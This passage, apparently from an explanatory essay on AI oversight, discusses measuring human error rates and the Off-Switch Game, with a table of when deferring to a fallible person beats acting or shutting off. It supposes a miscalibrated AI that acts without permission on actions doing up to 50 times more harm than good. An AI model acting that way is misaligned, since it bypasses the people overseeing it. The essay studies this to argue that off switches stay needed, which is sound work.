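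Irving answered the question about measurement with two suggestions. Where people answer more accurately with more time, expertise or teamwork, developers can compare ordinary answers with answers given under those conditions. Otherwise, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

Comparing ordinary answers with those of an expert panel can reveal slips and gaps in knowledge, but not errors that the experts share. If the panel disagrees with 2% of ordinary answers, and both are wrong about another 3%, the estimated error rate will be 2% when the true rate is 5%. Experts may also disagree with each other. Jafari and colleagues mention trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition. It may also take months to learn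 whether a reply helped a distressed person.

Raising $\varepsilon$ as far as usefulness allows gives the largest practical safety margin, but it does not measure human error, and people's real error rate may be higher still. Dai's objection therefore still applies to questions that nobody can check. It is weaker where more resources would produce better answers, because a developer can then at least find out that an assumed $\varepsilon$ is too low.

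### The off-switch game

If people often judge wrongly, a machine meant to serve them may have less reason to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem. In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, is uncertain. It can take the action, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide.

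If the person allows every beneficial action and stops every harmful one, proposing the action is worth

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The right side is the value of the better of the other two options, so deferring to the person is never worse. It is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad. If the machine is certain that the action is good, deferring gains nothing, and any chance that the person refuses by mistake makes deferring worse than acting.

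When people make mistakes, deferring can be worse than acting. In the example with 1,000 requests, asking prevents seven harmful actions and blocks about 50 harmless ones. It is therefore better than acting without permission only if a harmful action costs more than about seven times what a harmless one is worth. If the harm is more than 314 times the benefit, the three harmful actions that get through outweigh all the good ones, and the machine would do better to stay off. The same calculation for other error rates, with 1% of actions harmful, gives these limits:

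| The person's errors | Asking beats acting if the harm is more than | Asking beats staying off if the harm is less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 times the benefit | No limit |
| Misses 30% of harmful actions, refuses 5% of harmless ones | 7 times | 314 times |
| Misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuses 5% | 36 times | 109 times |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 99 times | 99 times |

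As the person's errors grow, the range in which asking is the best option shrinks, and for a coin toss it disappears.

A better prompt may raise only the upper limit of the range in which asking a person is best. With the short description that Hossain and colleagues tested, asking would be best when an action's potential harm is between 18 and 165 times its benefit. With their fullest prompt, the range would be 18 to 352. The lower limit stays the same because the fullest prompt leads people to catch more harmful requests but also to refuse more harmless ones. On these figures, the fullest prompt is most useful for the actions that could do the most damage.

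The game assumes a machine that aims only at the person's benefit and estimates the risks accurately, so it does not show that a machine should ignore people who make mistakes. A real system could have the wrong aim or the wrong estimates. If 1% of its actions are harmful but it estimates 0.1%, it will ask permission only when the possible harm is more than 71 times the benefit, instead of 7 times. It would then act without permission even when an action could do 50 times as much harm as good.

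An off switch is most useful when the machine's estimates are wrong, so a developer can't rely on those estimates to keep the switch working. The model also treats the person's error rate as fixed and considers only one decision. In practice, a refusal can teach the machine what the person wants, and a developer can reduce errors by showing people fewer requests and better evidence.
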